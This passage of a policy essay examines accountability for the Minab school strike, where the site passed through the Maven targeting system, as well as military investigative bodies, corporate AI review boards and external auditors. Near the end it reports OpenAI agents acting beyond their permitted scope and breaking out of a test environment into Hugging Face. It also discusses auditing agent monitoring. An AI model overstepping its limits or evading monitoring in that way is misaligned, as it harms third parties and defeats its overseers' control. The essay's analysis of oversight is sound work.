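The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 came after these cuts. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media reported 168. Early accounts described a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils listed were boys.

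The Pentagon seems to have worked out quickly who was responsible. Officials involved in its investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel knew within hours. In the first week, two officials told Reuters that US forces had probably carried out the strike, though they did not rule out evidence that would clear them (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by mid-March the preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion as the two officials (The Week, *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*).

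Hegseth then announced a formal investigation. Centcom had chosen a general from outside the command to lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," Hegseth said. The choice was sensible, because a Centcom officer would have been investigating colleagues, but Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, ordered the investigation.

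Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had found many small failures and no single catastrophic decision. The school's walls and sports pitch had been visible in satellite images for years before the strike. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left staff less time to finalise the target list. No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because few remained and partly because the command had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether it would have caught the error.

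A United Nations mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. A commander who fires knowing that a database entry may be wrong could be guilty of a crime, rather than the mistake of overlooking an old entry. International courts have not agreed on whether recklessness is enough for such a crime.

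The two accounts also differ on why the school became a target. According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials described an old classification of the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Both may be true, and the Pentagon's report could settle the matter. Neither would excuse a breach of the rule of precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that this rule also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

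The White House called the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The report is not legally binding (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), and the mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

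Officials say the Pentagon's own report has been almost complete for months. In October, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it at least until after the midterm elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing. CNN separately reported a delay to an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. Cooper linked the explosion to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

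Congress may force the Pentagon to publish the report. In October the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill contained a clause requiring the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft had similar language. This deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete. Legislators could instead set a calendar date and require an interim report if the investigation is unfinished by then.

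On 24 November a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case in which victims' families are claiming compensation from the United States, which is unlikely to pay even if the court orders it to. Outside groups have provided some of the information that an official report would normally contain. Airwars, which documents civilian deaths in war, published the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

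### What officials have said about AI at Minab

The site passed through the Maven Smart System, but the rest of the public evidence about AI's role comes mainly from anonymous sources. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing lists of recommended targets used to take hours, and Maven did much of that work in minutes.

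The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, the staff's belief in a check that did not exist may have done more harm than any fault in the software, because an officer who thinks the software already flags outdated entries has less reason to open the satellite image.

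Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence on each target and has already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to check target lists against public maps. That might have helped in Minab, because the school was labelled on online maps and had its own website.

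Nobody has published evidence that an AI model classified the school as a military site or chose to attack it. The site was already misclassified when it entered Maven. It remains unknown how the software ranked the site, what the officers saw on their screens, and how long they spent on it. Investigators could answer those questions only with the system's logs and the officers' testimony, and the Pentagon has both.

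### The Brereton inquiry

Australia's investigation of its special forces in Afghanistan shows what an office outside the chain of command can find. In 2016 a sociologist studying the special forces at the request of the head of the army, Angus Campbell, told him that soldiers were talking about unlawful killings. Campbell referred the matter to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, a permanent office that can compel serving members to answer questions. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, led the inquiry.

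Over more than four years, Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses and examined 57 incidents and issues. The public version of the team's report, released in November 2020, reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, none of them in the heat of battle. It identified 25 current or former personnel as perpetrators or accessories. Some soldiers had planted weapons or radios on bodies to make them look like fighters.

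Local people complained while the killings were going on. Brereton found that officers sent to make quick assessments tended to dismiss these complaints as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. The officers also trusted the patrols' own reports, which made the killings look lawful. The cases therefore ended at the credibility assessment, as most of the American ones did, although here some of the soldiers had falsified the evidence.

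The inquiry compelled soldiers to testify, but prosecutors cannot use a soldier's answers against that soldier. In 2021 the government set up a separate Office of the Special Investigator to build criminal cases without those answers. That August the Taliban took over Afghanistan, which made it much harder to visit sites or find witnesses. Brereton had recommended that police consider the conduct of 19 people. In March 2023 they charged a former soldier, Oliver Schulz, with the war crime of murder over the shooting of an Afghan man in a field in 2012. At the end of 2025 he was the only person charged, and he had not yet stood trial. The evidence in his case includes film that the patrol itself recorded on a soldier's helmet camera.

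The Australian government also appointed a three-member oversight panel, led by Vivienne Thom, a former inspector-general of intelligence, to check whether the defence department carried out Brereton's recommendations. The panel reported directly to the minister. Most inquiries have no one from outside the department who returns to check what has changed. In its final report, the panel criticised senior officers for not accepting public responsibility for decisions that had contributed to the misconduct. Brereton had found no evidence that commanders above the patrols knew of the killings, but he thought they bore moral responsibility for what happened under them.

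In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced that the government had dealt with 139 of Brereton's 143 recommendations and had withdrawn medals from some commanders. The government created a compensation scheme for victims' families the same year, although Brereton had urged it in 2020 not to wait for criminal trials. At the time of Marles's announcement, David McBride, a former military lawyer who had leaked documents about the special forces to journalists, was in prison.

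Campbell, by then chief of the defence force, accepted the findings and apologised to the people of Afghanistan on the day the report came out. Many veterans objected that he had condemned the accused before any trial.

### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel has had a permanent body for this work since 2014, the General Staff's fact-finding mechanism. It looks into what the military calls exceptional incidents, usually strikes that may have broken the law of armed conflict. Its members are officers from outside the chain of command under examination. They collect records and testimony and pass them to the Military Advocate General, the military's top lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. As in Australia, prosecutors cannot use what soldiers tell the mechanism, so the military police have to start any criminal investigation from the beginning.

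The mechanism resulted from a government commission led by the retired judge Jacob Turkel, which concluded in 2013 that Israel's system broadly met international standards. The civilian attorney general and the Supreme Court can also review the advocate general's decisions. Critics object that the advocate general advises commanders on which attacks are lawful and then decides whether to investigate those same attacks. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem stopped sending complaints to the military in 2016 because it thought the system existed to protect soldiers.

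After the 2014 war in Gaza, the Israeli military received about 500 complaints concerning some 360 incidents. Prosecutors charged three soldiers, all in connection with looting, and brought no charges over any strike.

Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, searched English-language news reports on the war that began in October 2023 for cases in which the Israeli military had said it was investigating, or would investigate, harm to Palestinians. It found 52 cases up to the end of June 2025.

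| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 1 |
| Other finding of a violation | 5 |
| Closed with no finding of fault | 7 |
| Still open, or no outcome reported | 39 |

The prison sentence was seven months, for a reservist who had abused detainees. The count leaves out investigations that English-language news didn't cover, and some of the incidents were recent. But even if every open case eventually produced a finding, the military would have left many families waiting more than a year for it.

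The Israeli military says it examines exceptional incidents and opens criminal investigations where it suspects an offence. In August 2024 it reported 74 criminal investigations; 52 of them concerned the death or mistreatment of detainees, and six the unlawful use of force. Detention cases are easier to prove because there are medical records and guard rosters. For a strike, investigators need the target file and evidence of what the commander believed.

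The mechanism can work quickly. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers, six of them from abroad. Four days later the military published its main findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three more, including the general heading its southern command. Much of this speed was due to pressure from the victims' governments, and few Palestinian families can call on such pressure. The charity still asked for an independent investigation.

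Officials who investigate soldiers also take a political risk. In July 2024, after military police detained reservists suspected of abusing a prisoner at the Sde Teiman base, a crowd that included members of parliament broke into the base in protest. The advocate general, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned in October 2025 after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video from that case.

### A commission that needs consent

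The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, established in 1991 under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, has 15 members and can investigate alleged grave breaches and other serious violations of the law of armed conflict, including those that harm civilians. It can act without fresh consent only if the complaining state and the accused state have both accepted its authority in advance, and fewer than 80 states have done so. Otherwise, the parties must agree to each inquiry. The commission reports to them in confidence and cannot publish its findings unless they all agree.

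States have never used the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission for a formal inquiry under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its only investigation was in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to examine an explosion that had killed a paramedic on one of the organisation's patrols in eastern Ukraine. The commission's experts concluded that the patrol had hit an anti-vehicle mine and had not been specifically targeted.

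In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The charity asked for an inquiry by the commission, which offered its services to the American and Afghan governments, but neither accepted. The US military investigated the attack, disciplined 16 people without criminal charges, and published a redacted report of some 3,000 pages within seven months. More than nine months have already passed since civilians were harmed in Minab.

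The commission could not examine Minab without permission either, because Iran, like the United States, has not joined the Protocol. A government that expects to be cleared has some reason to give permission, but one that fears the findings can ignore the request. A permanent review body that cannot compel access may therefore wait decades for its first case.

### Why so few findings go against the armed force

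Cases drop out at different stages in the four records, which also differ in how incidents were selected. Brereton chose incidents that already looked suspicious, for example, while the Pentagon's files include every report that reached the assessors. Because the selection differs, readers can compare the stages across the records but not the percentages.

| Record | Cases at the start | What survived | Where most cases stopped |
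|---|---|---|---|
| US files on Iraq and Syria | 1,311 reports | 216 credible reports, no recorded discipline | Credibility assessment |
| Brereton inquiry | 57 incidents and issues | 23 incidents of alleged unlawful killing, one person charged by the end of 2025 | Quick assessments during the war; later, between referral and charge |
| Israel, October 2023 to June 2025 | 52 announced investigations | Six findings of a violation | No reported outcome |
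| Minab | One strike | An investigation that officials call nearly complete | Publication |

Armed forces usually explain low rates by saying that their people obeyed the law, and often they did. A commander can lawfully attack a headquarters while expecting some civilian deaths, and some reports blame the wrong air force or are false. Lawful conduct could well explain why many of the 216 credible American reports led to no punishment, but not why assessors rejected reports of deaths that had happened, because the assessment did not depend on whether the strike was lawful.

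Missing evidence explains those rejections better. Suppose a force receives 1,000 reports, and its strikes harmed civilians in 500 of them. Assessors find the matching strike for 400 of the 500, and the video shows signs of civilians in 160 of those. The force would announce that 16 per cent of reports were credible, almost exactly the American rate, even though half were true and nobody had acted in bad faith. It would announce the same figure if only 160 reports were true and the assessors had caught every one. The rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the survey around Mosul suggests that the assessors were missing many true reports.

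Placing investigators inside the command adds to the problem, though it is hard to say by how much. The best evidence is Brereton's account of officers who dismissed local complaints. The Minab case is evidence against this, since people inside the Pentagon apparently blamed their own side within days. An independent investigator would probably have reached the same conclusion, and would have helped the public only if they had the right to publish it. The World Central Kitchen case also shows that a military can discipline its own senior officers when it wants to.

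Narrow criteria matter most once investigators know what happened. If an analyst recorded a change in the wrong system, a planner had too little time, and an officer trusted a check that did not exist, perhaps none of them committed a crime, in which case their superiors are not liable under command responsibility either. Mistakes involving AI are more likely to resemble this than the killings that Brereton investigated. An investigator who asks only whether someone committed a crime will close such a case, leaving the database uncorrected.

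A standing reviewer could measure how many true reports an armed force rejects. It could randomly pick 50 of the 1,095 American reports that the military did not accept and interview survivors by telephone or through local researchers. If ten were true, the best estimate would be that about 220 of the 1,095 were true, which would roughly double the number of credible cases. With a sample that small, the real number could be anywhere from about 110 to 370. Even at the low figure, a commander would know that the assessments were missing real deaths, and the interviews would show which kind of evidence the assessors had lacked.

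## What company review boards did when they disagreed with management

A company that sets up a review board usually chooses the members, pays them and decides what they see, much as an armed force chooses who investigates its strikes. Several of these boards have been through a public conflict, and in some cases management had either more or less freedom than the board's founding documents suggested.

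### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). They included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

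The council had no part in Google's decisions. According to 9to5Google (2019), an internal "responsible innovation team" assessed each project first, and senior experts and a separate council of senior executives dealt with the hardest ones.

MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry soon signed a letter against the council's make-up. They objected mainly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that another member had already resigned, and that the drone executive's seat had revived worries about military AI. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

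Google's council never gave any advice for the company to reject, although people often cite it as a failure of advisory boards. The dispute was over appointments, which Google had made without its staff's agreement. Google could abolish the council by adding a note to a blog post.

### The weapons pledge

Google had published its AI principles in June 2018, after a larger staff protest over Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. In the principles, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

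The pledge was narrower than many employees believed. As TIME pointed out, it did not rule out sales to armed forces, and Google could build technology that might do harm if it judged "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The principal purpose of a general-purpose cloud service is not to injure people, so a reviewer could have approved Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, without misreading the pledge.

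The founders of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, made Google agree that nobody would use the lab's technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the technology's use, but the board met only once before Google's general principles replaced it. DeepMind's leaders failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and Google merged the lab with its other main AI team in 2023.

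In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to do three things:

- investigate claims that armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud
- end military customers' access to DeepMind technology
- set up a new governance body to keep such customers out in future

At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms. By August, Google had taken none of the three requested steps, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

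Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, argued at the time that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Their argument is serious, and Google was entitled to change its policy, but Google did not need any outside body's approval and did not have to notify one.

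Employees renewed their request after Google accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking union recognition. They wanted Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let staff refuse work on moral grounds. Google replied that the staff as a whole had not voted. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had left staff with less bargaining power than they had in 2018.

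### Axon's armed drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with a better record. In 2022 the board was four years old and had 13 members, with expertise in AI, policing, privacy and civil liberties. It could only advise, but Axon showed it products still in development and often took its advice. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives two examples: Axon announced in 2019 that it would not put facial recognition in its body cameras, and it withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

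In 2021 Axon told the board about an idea for a drone carrying a Taser, which police might use instead of a gun. The board voted 8–4 in spring 2022 against even a small trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) notes that he had already outlined drones in schools in a 2019 book. Axon's AI ethics board had warned the company for years against real-time surveillance, and its members pleaded with the company to hold back. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics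 Board Members* (2022), Axon broke its commitment to consult the board by going ahead.

Axon had already halted the project when nine members announced their resignations on 6 June. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith had defended announcing the project as a contribution to public debate about school safety. It is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to Axon's decision to halt it. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group, credited both the board and people who had complained on social media, and described the plan as thwarted "for now".

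Members can resign only once, and those who left could no longer see Axon's unreleased products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, a feature the company had ruled out on the board's advice six years earlier.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. It had more formal power than Axon's board, because a new model needed its approval. But in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test. When a former OpenAI employee described the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed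 it.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the episode in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model had not posed a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The safety board had no chance to refuse, because its power depended on someone submitting the model and Microsoft evidently had a copy it could run without the board's approval. A technical control might have helped more than a firmer rule. If the servers that answer public queries accepted only models digitally signed by the reviewers, an engineer who wanted to skip the review would have to bypass that check deliberately and leave a record.

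OpenAI's directors also learned about the safety board's work second-hand. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, says that in winter 2022 Altman, the chief executive, told them the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the India test. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they could have spotted the discrepancy in the approvals the same day.

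At the trial, Musk's lawyers made the related allegation that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His answer assumed that the allegation was true.

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. McCauley later testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". At the time, though, the directors gave the public and the staff only a vague explanation,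 so few people outside the boardroom had a reason to take their side.

### What Meta obeys and what it considers

Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first four co-chairs in 2020 and helped them choose the other initial members. It also put $130 million into a separate trust that pays the board, so management cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries. Meta has promised to obey the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, but Meta must reply to them publicly.

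The Oversight Board's first major case was Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected to making it indefinite, which Facebook's rules did not provide for. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and within a month Facebook set the suspension at two years. But during the review, Facebook had refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions.

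The board had more trouble getting information from Facebook that autumn. Although it could require the company to restore a post, it had to learn from The Wall Street Journal the size of "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users extra protection from the normal rules. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The reviewers, facts and management were the same for both, so Meta's promise to follow the board's orders, which did not cover recommendations, probably explains much of the difference. But suspending a head of government is also a much bigger step than deleting a video.

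Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company in 14 of its 20 decisions in 2021. In December 2025 the board said that Meta had consistently followed its content decisions and had implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. In that percentage, a small change to a help page counts as much as a reform of cross-check. The board's content decisions are binding, but they cover very few users. It had received over 1.1 million appeals by the end of 2021, or about 55,000 for each decision it published that year.

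Meta has also kept the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI now has a committee whose powers depend partly on an agreement with public officials. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware dropped their potential objections to a restructuring in which OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept control of a new for-profit company. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a separate Delaware statement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be that the company's directors must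 consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

The committee belongs to the OpenAI foundation's board and can halt the release of a model. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett describes a "pretty active role" for it, including control over safety procedures. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that it had four members in late 2025 and that Altman had left it the year before. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He does not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

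The other members are less separate from the company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, by October 2026, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met it in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. A director who votes to hold back a model may therefore have to explain the lost revenue to the company's board.

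Kolter said in 2025 that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The clearest test so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain's statement did not credit Kolter's committee with the decision. The committee may have insisted on the delay in private, or the staff may have decided without it. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a release for safety reasons, but it is not evidence that the committee can make it do so.

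The committee's power over releases also did not help in the summer, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI company Hugging Face, because the test did not involve a public release. To prevent such an incident, the committee would have had to use its other power, over safety procedures, and have enough staff to inspect them. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses the company of dissolving its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, just before the breach. OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Either way, the committee's four part-time directors depend heavily on such teams for evidence.

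One strength of OpenAI's committee is that management cannot quietly dissolve it. According to Mondaq, only the foundation can appoint or remove the company's directors, and Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of major governance changes. Google's 2019 council had no such protection. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to publish how many releases the committee delayed each year, without naming the models.

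### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has power over the company's decision-makers but not over their decisions. The company chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their successors. Members in late 2026 include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and, since October, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

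The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, through a special class of shares. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes these limits, citing the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its planned stock market listing. If the trustees thought a military contract violated Anthropic's usage policy, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei or replace some of them with directors who would. That would be a slow way to settle a dispute about one contract, and after OpenAI's experience in 2023, the trustees would also have to consider whether the staff would accept it.

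Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board, and that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

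There appears to be no public case of the trust changing a decision or of management defying it. There is also no public sign that the trust decided Anthropic's response in its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei handled the negotiations and announced the refusal himself, and the trustees may have supported him throughout. Because the trust's main power is to choose directors, it might also work mostly by choosing people who rarely need correcting, which would be hard for outsiders to tell apart from doing nothing.

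### Would a power to bind have saved the advisory boards?

| Body | Who chose the members | What it can or could see | Power over management | First serious conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Google | Cases Google brought to it | None | Google closed it over its membership |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Products in development | Advice | Axon announced the drones, then halted them |
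| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | Models submitted to it | Approval before release | Microsoft skipped the review |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first | Case files and Meta's answers | Binding on posts, advice on policy | Facebook complied but withheld some answers |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Safety information, including the company board's | Can halt releases | None in public |
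| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic at first | Unclear from public accounts | Elects most directors | None in public |

The evidence is mixed on whether advisory boards fail because they cannot bind the company. The Hun Sen case is the best evidence that they do, and Axon's drone announcement supports this too, since a veto would have covered that decision. But Axon had followed the same board's advice on facial recognition, and the Deployment Safety Board's power of approval did not help it. A binding power works only if the reviewers hear about a decision before it takes effect and if defying them would hurt the company more than obeying. Meta's promise meets both conditions for individual posts, because the post is already public, obeying does Meta almost no harm, and anyone can check whether Meta took it down.

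Military AI meets neither condition by default, because the reviewers may never hear of a classified use and the contract may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Publicity has sometimes had the effect of a veto. It helped to stop Axon's drones within days and led Google to leave Project Maven. Axon had no drone to sell yet, though, and its customers were police departments that answer to local politicians. The 2024 DeepMind letter also reached the press, but it concerned existing contracts with governments that wanted the service, and Google did nothing that the signatories asked for. Publicity can also work against reviewers. It ended Google's council, and in 2023 it helped Altman against directors who had tried to oversee him.

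Publicity also requires someone who is free to speak. Axon's board had begun writing a public report, and its members could resign with a detailed statement, whereas Kolter will not discuss whether his committee has delayed anything. A reviewer with a security clearance could go to prison for describing a classified deployment. Unclassified statistics, such as how often reviewers objected and were overridden, could partly substitute for such a description, but they would attract far less attention than a plan to put drones in schools.

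### The case for leaving the decision to executives

In 2023 OpenAI published a plan that let executives decide whether a model was safe to release. Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that an advisory group would send its reviews to both the executives and the board, and that the board could reverse the executives' decisions.

One argument for this design is that an identifiable person has to answer for the result. If a panel of part-time professors approves a model that then causes harm, the chief executive can blame the panel, and the panel can say it saw only what the company showed it. Executives and directors also have a legal duty of oversight that outside advisers generally lack.

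A second argument against a veto is that reviewers may take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product, so they have reason to refuse whenever they are unsure. They can also be wrong. Four of the 12 Axon board members who voted did not support the recommendation against a trial, and police might in some cases have used a Taser drone on someone they would otherwise have shot.

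These arguments justify letting executives overrule an adviser, but not without the directors' knowledge. OpenAI's directors could hardly hold Altman accountable for the India test when they did not know about it. An executive who overrules a reviewer should therefore have to give a signed, written reason, and the reviewer should send the original finding directly to the directors. Executives would still make ordinary product decisions, and the extra step would take the company an hour or two each time.

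The argument for executive control is weaker when a mistake cannot be undone, as when a developer copies a model onto a military's isolated network. The people harmed may also have no way to hold the executive who approved the delivery responsible. For such deliveries, it makes more sense to require advance approval from directors who have no stake in the sale, and to build that requirement into the delivery process so that an engineer cannot export the model without their signature.

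## Outside auditors and laws that check AI developers

Outside auditors do not owe their jobs to the managers they review, but until recently they could enter an AI company only if it invited them. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

### What an auditor compares

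An auditor needs stated commitments against which to check a developer's conduct. A usage policy mostly binds customers, so an auditor of the developer starts with the developer's safety framework. Some developers also publish standards for model behaviour. Under OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, a model should, among other things, stay within the scope of action people have agreed to.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers.

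Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) and that a person reads each alert within an hour. An auditor could take one month's computing records, which list 5,000 agent runs, and look for each one in the monitoring logs. If she finds only 4,700, the developer left 6 per cent unmonitored and the claim is false. She could then set up an agent that misbehaves on purpose and time the response. An engineer on the night shift might tell her that nobody reads alerts until morning. Her report should state what she checked, what she found and which records the company would not show her.

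Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss harm a model could do inside the company beforehand and reveal little about the monitoring and procedures around the model. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports this argument because it happened during an internal test.

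### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted scope and broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the review worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August to clear up questions about the data, and again in mid-August because their second draft said the data were incomplete. Until then they had worked from about 285 transcripts of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because of that draft, they received roughly a thousand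 more, for a total of about 1,300.

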